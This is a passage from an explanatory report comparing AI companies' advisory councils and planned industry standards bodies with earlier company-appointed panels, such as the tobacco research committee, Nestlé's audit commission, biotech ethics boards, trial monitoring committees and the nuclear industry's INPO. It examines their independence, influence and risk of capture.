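The wording of new laws will also matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The duty would cover dangers lawmakers haven't anticipated, but courts would have to decide which precautions are enough, and a company's lawyers would surely cite its council. SB 243's reminder rule leaves less room for that argument because a chatbot either sends the reminders every three hours or it doesn't.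 The group's proposal guards against empty compliance by also requiring companies to test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. A judge could then compare what the company's advisers recommended with how the product behaved.

### How councils compare with lobbying

A company that wants to change a law has more direct means than a council. An American agency drafting a rule, for instance, normally has to publish the draft and invite comments. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses that commented, but not to suit other groups.

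For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, for example through funding. These counts reflect what the experts worried about, not how much each method achieved. A council could contribute to agenda-setting or academic capture, but as part of a much larger effort to influence policy.

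The most direct way to change the law is to write it. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't have required the companies' outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

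Congress had not passed Anthropic's draft, so it isn't evidence that the method works, but it shows why companies might prefer drafting legislation to relying on a council's advice. A legislator can copy a clause into a bill, whereas someone has to turn a council's recommendation into legal language. If the company does that, it can choose which recommendations to leave out. But critics can attack a leaked clause more precisely than a general statement of support for regulation, as they did with Anthropic's.

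Councils and lobbying overlap when the members are former officials. Anthropic's national security council includes two former senators, who know how Congress works and whom to call. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress for someone else. After that, American law requires a person to register as a lobbyist only if they are paid, contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A council member who mostly gives advice and occasionally phones an old colleague wouldn't have to register. Outsiders can look up a company's quarterly spending on registered lobbying, but not its advisers' phone calls.

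## Company science panels in other industries

AI companies' councils are too new for anyone to know how they will turn out over decades. Companies in older industries also chose and paid their own outside experts, and lawsuits, archives and campaigners' records have since revealed much of what happened in private. Cigarette makers had scientists hand out research money, Nestlé had a commission judge its marketing against an international code, and biotechnology companies asked ethicists whether their research was acceptable.

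### The cigarette makers' scientists

By late 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and experiments on mice had drawn wide public attention to the link. That December, the heads of five American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

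On 4 January 1954, US tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, according to *TIRC Announced*. They said no one had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes their promise of an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

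Time called the first seven members prominent scientists and medical investigators. Their provisional chairman, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had been president of the University of Michigan and ran a respected laboratory in Maine. He became the committee's scientific director.

The scientists had real power over grants. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, McAllister, a former scientific director, testified for the companies that board members rated each application and that the director decided, on their advice, which projects to fund and how much to give them. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) told a cancer association that he and his colleagues had given independent scientists about $3.5 million in six years.

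In 1999 the US government sued the cigarette companies for fraud under a racketeering law. It won in 2006, and the companies appealed. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for the appeal, is the winning side's summary, but it quotes the trial court's findings and the companies' documents at length. The court found that the board kept almost entirely to projects with no direct bearing on smoking and lung cancer. Most of the money went into other possible causes of cancer, such as genes and environment.

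Honest research of this kind can still mislead the public. Suppose lung cancer has ten suspected causes, and the evidence already points strongly to smoking. An industry that pays for good studies of the other nine will get a steady supply of findings about heredity or polluted air. The findings may all be true, and none weakens the case against smoking. But someone who reads nine reports about other causes for every one about smoking will probably think scientists are still divided.

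The Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations and lobbying body, used the research to give that impression. In a 1968 pamphlet, it cited more than 300 independent studies that the industry had supported and claimed that nobody had yet determined whether cigarettes cause disease. By the end of 1974, the pamphlet and its later versions had more than a million copies in print.

Tobacco companies that wanted a particular answer could bypass the board. From 1966 to 1990 they spent more than $18 million on "special projects", which their lawyers directed and the board did not review. In 1970 someone at Philip Morris wrote that the company was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. The industry later used a similar arrangement at a research centre on second-hand smoke. The centre publicised its eminent scientific board, but only the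 companies' representatives could approve funding, and more than a third of the money went to projects that the scientists never reviewed.

In testimony, McAllister defended the advisory board's own grants. One section covers committee-funded publications that showed links to disease or addiction, and another covers citations of the committee's research by the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health official. Both are evidence against the idea that the scientists were frauds or that the committee censored everything awkward. They don't answer the court's main criticism, because each grant can be respectable while the programme as a whole avoids the question that smokers want answered.

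The scientists who joined in 1954 had a defensible position. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But the companies knew more than they admitted. In 1956, scientists at R.J. Reynolds isolated the carcinogen benzpyrene in cigarette smoke. The next year, the industry announced through the committee that scientists had failed to isolate it. By 1962, an internal Reynolds report called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming".

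The committee continued for another three decades after 1964, though it should have become hard to justify. The companies renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research because the old name sounded too much like an industry body. In 1969 it ran newspaper advertisements quoting its executive director, who said there was "no demonstrated causal relationship between smoking and any disease".

In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), the historian of medicine Allan Brandt argues that the tobacco industry created a scientific controversy by giving academics conflicts of interest, and that the resulting uncertainty undercut regulation. This is probably right, but nobody can say how many years the committee delayed it. The industry also had lobbyists and the support of politicians from tobacco-growing states. The committee didn't prevent all legislation, since Congress required a warning on cigarette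 packs in 1965 and voted to ban broadcast cigarette advertising in 1970. The industry's internal documents show its aims more clearly than the size of the committee's effect. One Philip Morris executive wrote that doubt would give smokers a "psychological crutch", which suggests that the companies wanted to keep their customers at least as much as they wanted to hold off legislators.

Settlements with American states ended the committee in 1998, and it stopped funding research the following year. The committee had given the companies decades of good publicity, but its files later helped the government prove fraud in court. In its *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, the court barred the companies from "reconstituting the form or function" of the committee, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict* records that, from 2023, the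 companies had to post corrective statements in shops that sold cigarettes.

### Nestlé's audit commission

Infant formula is dangerous where families lack clean water or over-dilute the powder because they can't afford enough of it. In the 1970s, campaigners accused companies selling it in poor countries of persuading mothers to give up breastfeeding. The industry adopted its own code in November 1975, but campaigners monitoring it reported that companies were still doing this, according to EBSCO. In 1977 the campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé, which had about half the market.

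In May 1981 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted an international code that, among other things, told companies not to advertise infant formula to the public or give mothers free samples. The code had no legal force unless governments wrote it into their own rules, and McGraw Hill's *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy* notes that only 25 of the WHO's 157 member countries had national codes by the end of 1983. Nestlé acted without waiting for them. In February 1982 it told its marketing staff how to follow the WHO's code, and that spring it set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission.

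Edmund Muskie, who had been a senator for more than 20 years and then secretary of state, chaired the Nestlé commission. Clergy and medical experts served with him. The commission could investigate complaints from the groups behind the boycott, decide whether they were valid and recommend what Nestlé should do, but it couldn't order the company to act.

It had much to correct in Nestlé's policy. *Response by Nestle to the WHO Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes*, a note in the journal Pediatrics, observed that the WHO's code covered every breast-milk substitute, but Nestlé had applied its instructions only to infant formula. This left out its weaning cereals and canned milks, which companies often marketed as early supplements to breast milk. Multinational Monitor (1982), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that by July campaigners had gone from cautious optimism to doubting the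 policy.

The commission recommended clarifications, and Nestlé revised its instructions in October 1982. By the tests that apply to AI councils, this is good evidence that the commission influenced the company, because the advice was specific, the earlier version is on record, and the company moved towards the advice. Nestlé might have made some of the changes anyway to satisfy the boycotters. The announcement also gave critics something to object to. Multinational Monitor's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* (1982) quotes Muskie praising the company's "willingness to respond positively" at Nestlé's own press conference.

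Campaigners also distrusted the commission because Nestlé had created it through the Nestlé Coordination Center for Nutrition, a Washington office headed by Rafael Pagan. *Action for Corporate Accountability*, an archive's guide to the campaigners' papers, describes the office's job as defusing the controversy and improving Nestlé's image, and calls the commission "purportedly independent".

### What ended the boycott

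Nestlé and the boycott's organisers signed an agreement on 25 January 1984, and the organisers called off the boycott in October. Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, say the commission was instrumental in the settlement, though Muskie was not a neutral judge because he chaired it. Multinational Monitor's *Babies At Risk* (1984) instead credits seven years of pressure on the company.

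The boycott went on for well over a year after the commission started work, so the commission's existence alone didn't satisfy the campaigners. By the end, Nestlé and the campaigners were arguing about free supplies to hospitals, warnings on labels, gifts to health workers and educational material for mothers, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, helped them agree on what the code required. The commission had already shown that Nestlé would change specific practices when someone compared them with the code. That probably made an agreement easier to reach, though the campaigners still had to push Nestlé into making one.

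The commission made its most disputed ruling after the boycott ended. In 1988 campaigners accused Nestlé of "dumping" free formula on hospitals in poor countries, where mothers who started using it could lose their own milk. The commission cleared the company. *Nestle's Not 'Dumping' Formula, Panel Finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Muskie's argument that if the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, wanted manufacturers to end free supplies, "it should say so".

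Campaigners thought the World Health Assembly had already banned free supplies of infant formula, and a timeline from WABA, an alliance of breastfeeding groups, says that it did so in May 1986. The assembly's resolution that month urged governments to make sure that hospitals got the small amounts they needed through normal purchasing, not as free or subsidised supplies. The campaigners were therefore right that the assembly wanted free supplies to hospitals to end, although Muskie was right that it had not addressed manufacturers directly. Nestlé had agreed to be judged by an outside standard, but it had also appointed the people who would interpret that standard when the wording was unclear.

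The commission closed in the early 1990s and seems to have had little effect on the law. Nestlé was applying the code in countries that had no matching law, which could have reduced the pressure for one or shown governments that companies could operate under one, but there is no good evidence for either effect. More recently, the accounting firm PwC has checked Nestlé's policies and conduct against the criteria of FTSE4Good, a stock market index for investors who care about companies' social record. The checks cover Nestlé's head office and countries where infants face high risks.

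### Company bioethics boards

In the 1990s Geron, a small Californian biotechnology company, was paying for research at three American universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. To obtain them, scientists may have to destroy an embryo a few days old, which many people regard as wrong. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*, executives expected a public debate and suggested an outside board to evaluate the ethics of the work. Thomas Okarma, the vice president for research, set one up in 1998.

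The board published its opinion, *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999), the following March. The five members, scholars of ethics and religion, all agreed that scientists could do the research ethically if they met certain conditions, including informed consent from the couples who donated embryos and a ban on cloning for reproduction. The members gave their reasons under their own names in a journal that bioethicists read, so anyone who disagreed could answer them.

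The board's unanimous opinion is a useful argument for allowing the research, but a poor guide to what ethicists in general thought. If half of all qualified ethicists would have approved the research, the chance that five chosen at random would all approve is about 3%. If 90% would have approved, the chance is about 59%. Unanimity therefore suggests either that the profession broadly agreed or that the members weren't a random sample. They likely weren't a random sample whether or not the profession agreed, because an ethicist who considered the research gravely wrong would probably have refused to join. Members may also have persuaded one another.

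The opinion reached people who advised on policy. Two of its authors, Karen Lebacqz and Ted Peters, spoke in January 1999 to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the president. A paper in *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, a later report by another presidential council, cites the board alongside that commission and the National Academy of Sciences. The paper surveys the debate, so the citation doesn't show that the board influenced the law. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that scientists had already made, a restriction the board had not proposed. Geron gave up its stem cell work in 2011 to concentrate on cancer drugs.

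Two bioethicists from the University of Pennsylvania, Arthur Caplan and Glenn McGee, resigned in 2001 from the ethics board of Advanced Cell Technology, which was working on cloned embryos. According to Christianity Today (2001), Caplan complained that the company used his name without asking for his advice, and McGee called corporate ethics boards "rubber stamps".

### The dispute over paid ethicists

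Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, turned these complaints into a general case against company money. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), he lists well-known ethicists on the boards of biotechnology companies, some paid and some unpaid, and writes that such consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs".

Thomas Donaldson, who directed an ethics programme at the Wharton business school, had compared ethics consultants to accountants, who take a company's money but stay honest because they need a good reputation. Elliott replies that an outsider can catch an accountant who ignores false books, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist has changed their mind for money, because ethicists disagree with one another and may change their minds for good reasons. He adds that outsiders can't tell whether a company hired an ethicist for integrity or for agreeing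 with its plans.

Another part of the argument against companies paying ethicists would hold even if the money influenced nobody. A police officer who takes cash from a speeding driver and writes the ticket anyway has still taken a bribe. Elliott thinks the public trusts ethicists, like judges, partly because they have no financial interest in what they judge.

Elliott also describes how the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, lost funding after publishing a journal issue that questioned how freely doctors prescribed antidepressants. Eli Lilly, which made the antidepressant Prozac, withdrew its $25,000 annual gift, the center's largest from any company. Some bioethicists took the editors' decision to publish despite this funding as proof that company money didn't control them. Elliott expects that if ethicists have to choose between criticism and funding often enough, they will eventually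 choose the funding.

Among the defenders, Evan DeRenzo, who advised a drug company for an hourly fee, told Elliott that everyone has an interest in how their work turns out. *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*, in First Things, reports that Caplan compared the problem to that of magazines that carry paid advertisements and said, at least half joking, that the trouble with corporate money in bioethics was that there wasn't enough of it. Caplan's resignation from a company that was paying him is some evidence for Donaldson's point that reputation matters. It also supports Elliott, because the company had already been able to use Caplan's name.

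DeRenzo's answer is weaker. Everyone has interests, but a company can stop paying a fee when it dislikes the advice, and company-funded drug trials tend to favour their sponsors. Disclosure helps readers only a little. Elliott points out that ethicists rarely mentioned their fees on television, and that journals that required disclosure didn't ask how much they were paid.

The profession's response added to the doubts. A task force report on paid consulting endorsed the practice, and The American Prospect's *Pill Pushovers* (2003) reported that eight of the report's ten authors disclosed industry funding. Their reasoning could still be right, since people who have advised companies know most about how it works. But most of them had a stake in the question, and a panel with fewer such members would have been more persuasive.

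### How AI councils compare

The older panels differed most in the standards they judged the company against, who chose their questions, and how much of their answers the public saw. OpenAI's well-being council is in the last row.

| Panel | Yardstick | Who chose the questions | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research committee | Merit of each research proposal, not the safety of cigarettes | The industry set the limits, and its lawyers ran the special projects | Grantees' papers, and the industry's claims about them |
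| Nestlé's audit commission | The WHO's code, as the commission interpreted it | Largely campaigners, through their complaints | The commission's findings |
| Geron's ethics board | The members' own moral reasoning | Geron | A signed article with reasons |
| OpenAI's well-being council | None that OpenAI has announced | OpenAI | What OpenAI shares, and leaks |

Like the tobacco committee, AI councils can end up with respectable people answering good questions while the company keeps the awkward one from them. When Axon planned Taser drones for schools, it bypassed its board, much as the cigarette makers' lawyers bypassed the tobacco committee. OpenAI's council avoided this at least once, when its members were able to oppose adult mode.

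The comparison with tobacco fails in other ways. From 1964 onwards, cigarette companies denied harm that scientists had established and their own researchers had reported to them, and they kept denying it for decades. Researchers are still working out how often chatbots harm people, and which people. OpenAI has also admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion. If the courts accept the Raine family's claim that executives knew the product would endanger vulnerable users, the two cases will look more alike. Even then, cigarettes kill people who smoke them as intended, while an AI company can remove many of a chatbot's dangerous behaviours and keep the product, so its advisers have something useful to do.

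Nestlé's commission had a standard written by someone else, which AI councils most obviously lack. Campaigners could compare the company's instructions with the WHO's code and point out that cereals were missing. An AI company could give its council a similar standard by asking it to judge the product against a law such as California's SB 243, and by letting parents or charities submit complaints. Checking would be harder, though, because chatbot conversations are private. Campaigners could find the posters, samples and free tins that formula companies left in hospitals, while outsiders checking a chatbot depend on what users reveal, on tests like Common Sense Media's, and on records the company chooses to make available.

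In form, most AI councils are closest to Geron's board, in which one company picked a few academics to advise it on a new technology before anyone had agreed on the rules. They have the same weakness, because a company can look for experts whose views it already likes. But Geron's board published its full reasoning, whereas the public learned of the objections to adult mode from unnamed sources.

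Elliott's complaint that nobody can check an ethicist's opinion applies less to advisers to AI companies. No experiment could show Geron's board whether destroying an embryo is wrong, but much of what a well-being council judges is factual, such as whether a reminder to take a break makes people less dependent on a chatbot. If its members say a safeguard works and the company publishes the test results, other researchers can check whether they are right.

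## Outside panels that regulators require or rely on

Some outside panels have the same kinds of members as a company's council, and companies sometimes appoint and pay them too. But a regulator, an insurer or rival companies act on these panels' conclusions, so a company that ignores them may lose a drug approval or pay more for insurance.

### Data monitoring committees

When a drug company tests a medicine on thousands of patients over several years, someone has to watch for signs that the drug is harming patients, or that it works so well that giving others a placebo is no longer fair. The company's own staff are a poor choice because people who know how a trial is going may change it, for example by recruiting different patients or redefining success. So the trial's sponsor, usually the company, appoints a data monitoring committee, a small outside panel of doctors and at least one statistician.

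This committee looks weak by the tests of independence that apply to a company's council, because the sponsor chooses its members, pays them and requires them to keep the results secret while the trial runs. But only the members and the statistician who prepares their reports see how patients on the drug are doing compared with the other patients in the trial. The sponsor's staff join an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data, then leave before the members discuss the comparison.

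The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires these committees only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent. In its 2006 guidance, it recommends them more widely, especially for large trials that measure deaths or other serious outcomes. It asks sponsors to agree on a written charter with the committee, keep people with serious financial conflicts off it, and hide the interim comparisons from the company's managers. It also asks sponsors to report any recommendation the committee makes about safety, and to hand over the minutes of its closed meetings after the trial. A draft update in 2024 kept the same basic design.

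The committee can only recommend stopping a trial, but a sponsor that rejects the advice has to justify doing so to the agency that will decide whether it may sell the drug.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Statisticians use a test statistic to compare two groups of patients. It measures how large the difference between them is relative to what chance alone would usually produce. If a drug has no effect, the statistic will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time. If a committee checks halfway through the trial and again at the end, and accepts a result outside that range either time, the chance of wrongly finding an effect rises to about 8%.

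In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at early looks at the data. With equally spaced looks, the threshold at each look is a constant multiplied by the square root of (total number of looks ÷ number of looks so far). For two looks the constant is about 1.98, so the first threshold is about 1.98 × √2, or 2.80, and the second is 1.98. A useless drug has about a 0.5% chance of passing the first threshold.

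Suppose 1,000 people in a trial get a drug, another 1,000 get a placebo, and researchers count the heart attacks in each group. The table shows two possible results at the halfway check and one at the end.

| When the committee looks | Heart attacks on placebo | Heart attacks on the drug | Test statistic | Threshold | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, 500 in each group | 60 | 40 | 2.11 | 2.80 | Continue |
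| Halfway, 500 in each group | 60 | 34 | 2.82 | 2.80 | Stop, because the drug works |
| End, 1,000 in each group | 120 | 92 | 2.03 | 1.98 | Conclude that the drug works |

The committee and the sponsor choose the thresholds before anyone has seen a result, so neither can change them to suit the data. Otherwise, a sponsor that saw 40 heart attacks in the treatment group and 60 in the control group might want to announce a success, but if the numbers were reversed, it might find reasons to wait for more data.

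The committee still uses judgment. It may let a trial continue past the threshold to learn more about side effects, and many committees recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop for success.

### The VIGOR trial

The drug company Merck ran the VIGOR trial to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one or the other. In November 1999, the trial's monitoring committee saw that 79 of roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, according to documents from later lawsuits that National Public Radio reported in 2006.

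The table's calculation gives a test statistic of about 3.5 for those figures, well beyond the strict early threshold. The committee let the trial run to its planned end a few months later and asked Merck for a separate analysis of heart problems.

The committee had some reason to hesitate. Merck had designed the trial to measure stomach problems, and a committee that watches many outcomes will sometimes see a large difference in one of them by chance. The trial also had no placebo group, so the members couldn't tell whether Vioxx was damaging hearts or naproxen was protecting them, as aspirin does.

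But the committee's ties to Merck made its decision hard to trust. The chair's family owned Merck shares worth about $70,000, and around the end of the trial the chair agreed to consult for the company at $5,000 a day. A Merck statistician prepared the committee's comparisons. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA prefers a statistician from outside the sponsor. These ties don't prove that the members favored Merck, since independent experts might have made the same decision.

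Merck attributed the difference to naproxen and sold Vioxx for four more years. In September 2004 the monitoring committee of another Merck trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, recommended stopping the trial because of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug within days. The placebo comparison made it much harder to attribute the committee's finding to anything other than Vioxx.

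### FDA advisory committees

The FDA also has its own panels to advise it on difficult decisions, such as whether to approve a drug whose benefits are in doubt. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets rules for such groups across the US government. Agencies must announce meetings in advance, hold them in public with limited exceptions, and make the documents available. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. At a typical meeting on a drug, the company and the FDA's staff each present their analysis. Members question both, then vote and give their reasons.

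Because both the votes and the agency's decisions are public, researchers can compare them. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross did this in a 2019 study of recommendations from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its committees' advice in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in about three quarters of those and more lenient in the rest.

The FDA's staff may have reached many of the same views as its outside panels on their own, but nobody can even calculate how often OpenAI agrees with its well-being council.

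Public advice also makes it easier to see when an agency doesn't follow it. In November 2020, ten of eleven FDA advisers voted that the evidence for Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, didn't show that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June. Three of the advisers resigned, and because the evidence and the vote were public, they could explain exactly why. Congress investigated, Medicare restricted coverage, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

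### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Its votes also decide which vaccines most private health plans must cover free of charge.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee and appointed new ones. He cited the members' financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, a newsletter linked to a vaccine-critical group he once led. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, already suing over his vaccine policies, extended their case to the new appointments.

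Each side was in effect accusing the other of capture, meaning that a panel set up to serve the public had come to serve someone else. Whichever side was right about the old members, the law let one official replace the whole panel at once, and the panel's power over insurance gave that official a reason to do it. If a company gave its council real power without protecting the members' seats, its managers would have a similar reason to control who sits on it.

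The balance rule gave the medical groups grounds to sue. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the appointments and the new committee's votes. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer who supports the dismissals, says the judge relied on two requirements, that the committee be fairly balanced and that its members have the right credentials. Murphy also suspended changes to the childhood vaccine schedule that the CDC had made without consulting the committee. Nobody outside a company could bring such a case over its council, because no law requires the council to be balanced or the company to consult it.

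The order may not last. Appeals judges questioned its legal basis at an October hearing, and Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one said he couldn't tell what authority it rested on. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer argued the ruling kept the committee from meeting because any new appointments might end up in court too. Siri disagrees, arguing that Kennedy's department could have appointed a new committee at any time. Experts interviewed by the Guardian also thought it could, as long as Kennedy followed the proper procedure.

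In early December 2026 the committee was still frozen, and the CDC was taking nominations for new members. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that private insurers don't have to cover Moderna's new type of flu vaccine, which the FDA approved in August for people aged 50 and over, because the committee hasn't recommended it. If the committee doesn't act by the end of the year, insurers won't have to cover the vaccine until at least January 2029, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises the Guardian's report. Physicians' groups have written their own advice, and the insurers' trade association says its members will keep covering, through 2027, the vaccines the committee had already recommended.

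The court could stop Kennedy's panel from acting, but doing so left the country without a working panel. Fixed, staggered terms would have made it harder to remove every member at once.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set its own safety standards and check that companies met them. By the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

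About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes experienced operators from other companies, who watch how people run the reactor, do maintenance and handle mistakes. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1, the best, to 5. Unlike a council, INPO observes the work directly and judges every company by the same standards.

In 2011 the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and found several reasons for electricity companies to care about their INPO scores. INPO shows the scores to all the chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The companies' jointly owned insurer considers the scores when it sets premiums. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant, has access to INPO's findings.

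The companies also depend on one another. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book, the standard study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO told the owner's directors that the problems extended to top management, and the president and the chairman soon left.

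The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme went for years without inspections like INPO's. But INPO also had an easier job, because it had only a few dozen companies to inspect. They mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could let a rival's engineers look around without losing customers.

INPO's method has limits. It keeps its reports on individual plants secret, so the public can't check them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Both INPO and government inspectors had missed it. American plants did become safer after 1979, but the government also tightened its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

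### The standards authority AI companies are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but it is backed by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong, and FINRA can fine them or expel them, which ends their business with the public.

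Under Hassabis's plan, the US government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source projects. The industry would provide most of the funding. Companies would at first volunteer their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

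Other AI companies' leaders welcomed the proposal, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

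By late September the plan no longer included government oversight, its most important feature. In The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, people familiar with the plans said that the three companies would go ahead without it and hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the companies had wanted a federal role, but a draft White House order on the subject failed to win enough support within the administration.

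A fuller summary in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links that failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting accidents, explain how companies should meet their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether it should test models itself.

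The group also had not settled who would lead it. The names under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Paul Christiano, as a scientific adviser. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so if he accepted, he would be helping to set standards for a company he also helps to oversee.

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's position is that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body in charge. The authority's founders expect Meta to be outside its first round of evaluations, though its standards might cover Meta later. A brokerage, by contrast, can't stay outside FINRA and keep selling shares to the public.

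Less than a week later, on 29 September, Zuckerberg signed a White House accord on AI safety, along with OpenAI's president and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord was easier for Zuckerberg to accept because each company makes its own arrangements and doesn't answer to a common body.

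Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also said they would aim to have a board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review whether they had kept to the accord. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the new authority launches in 2027, the companies will have hired their first auditors before it can certify any.

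| Arrangement | Who oversees it | Can a company stay out? | What happens if it fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Generally not, if it deals with the public | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Hassabis's proposal | The US government | At first, but not once the review becomes compulsory | Eventually, no release in the American market |
| The planned standards authority | Nobody outside the industry, as of September 2026 | Probably, though the companies hadn't settled membership | Not settled |
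| The White House accord | A government task force with no legal power to enforce it | Yes | No penalty |

Joining could still matter to some companies. Large customers might insist on a certified auditor, or an insurer might charge less to companies that use one, as happens with nuclear plants. But the authority's founders are also rivals, and the government may not let them punish one another. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies can agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", or protecting the leading companies from competition.

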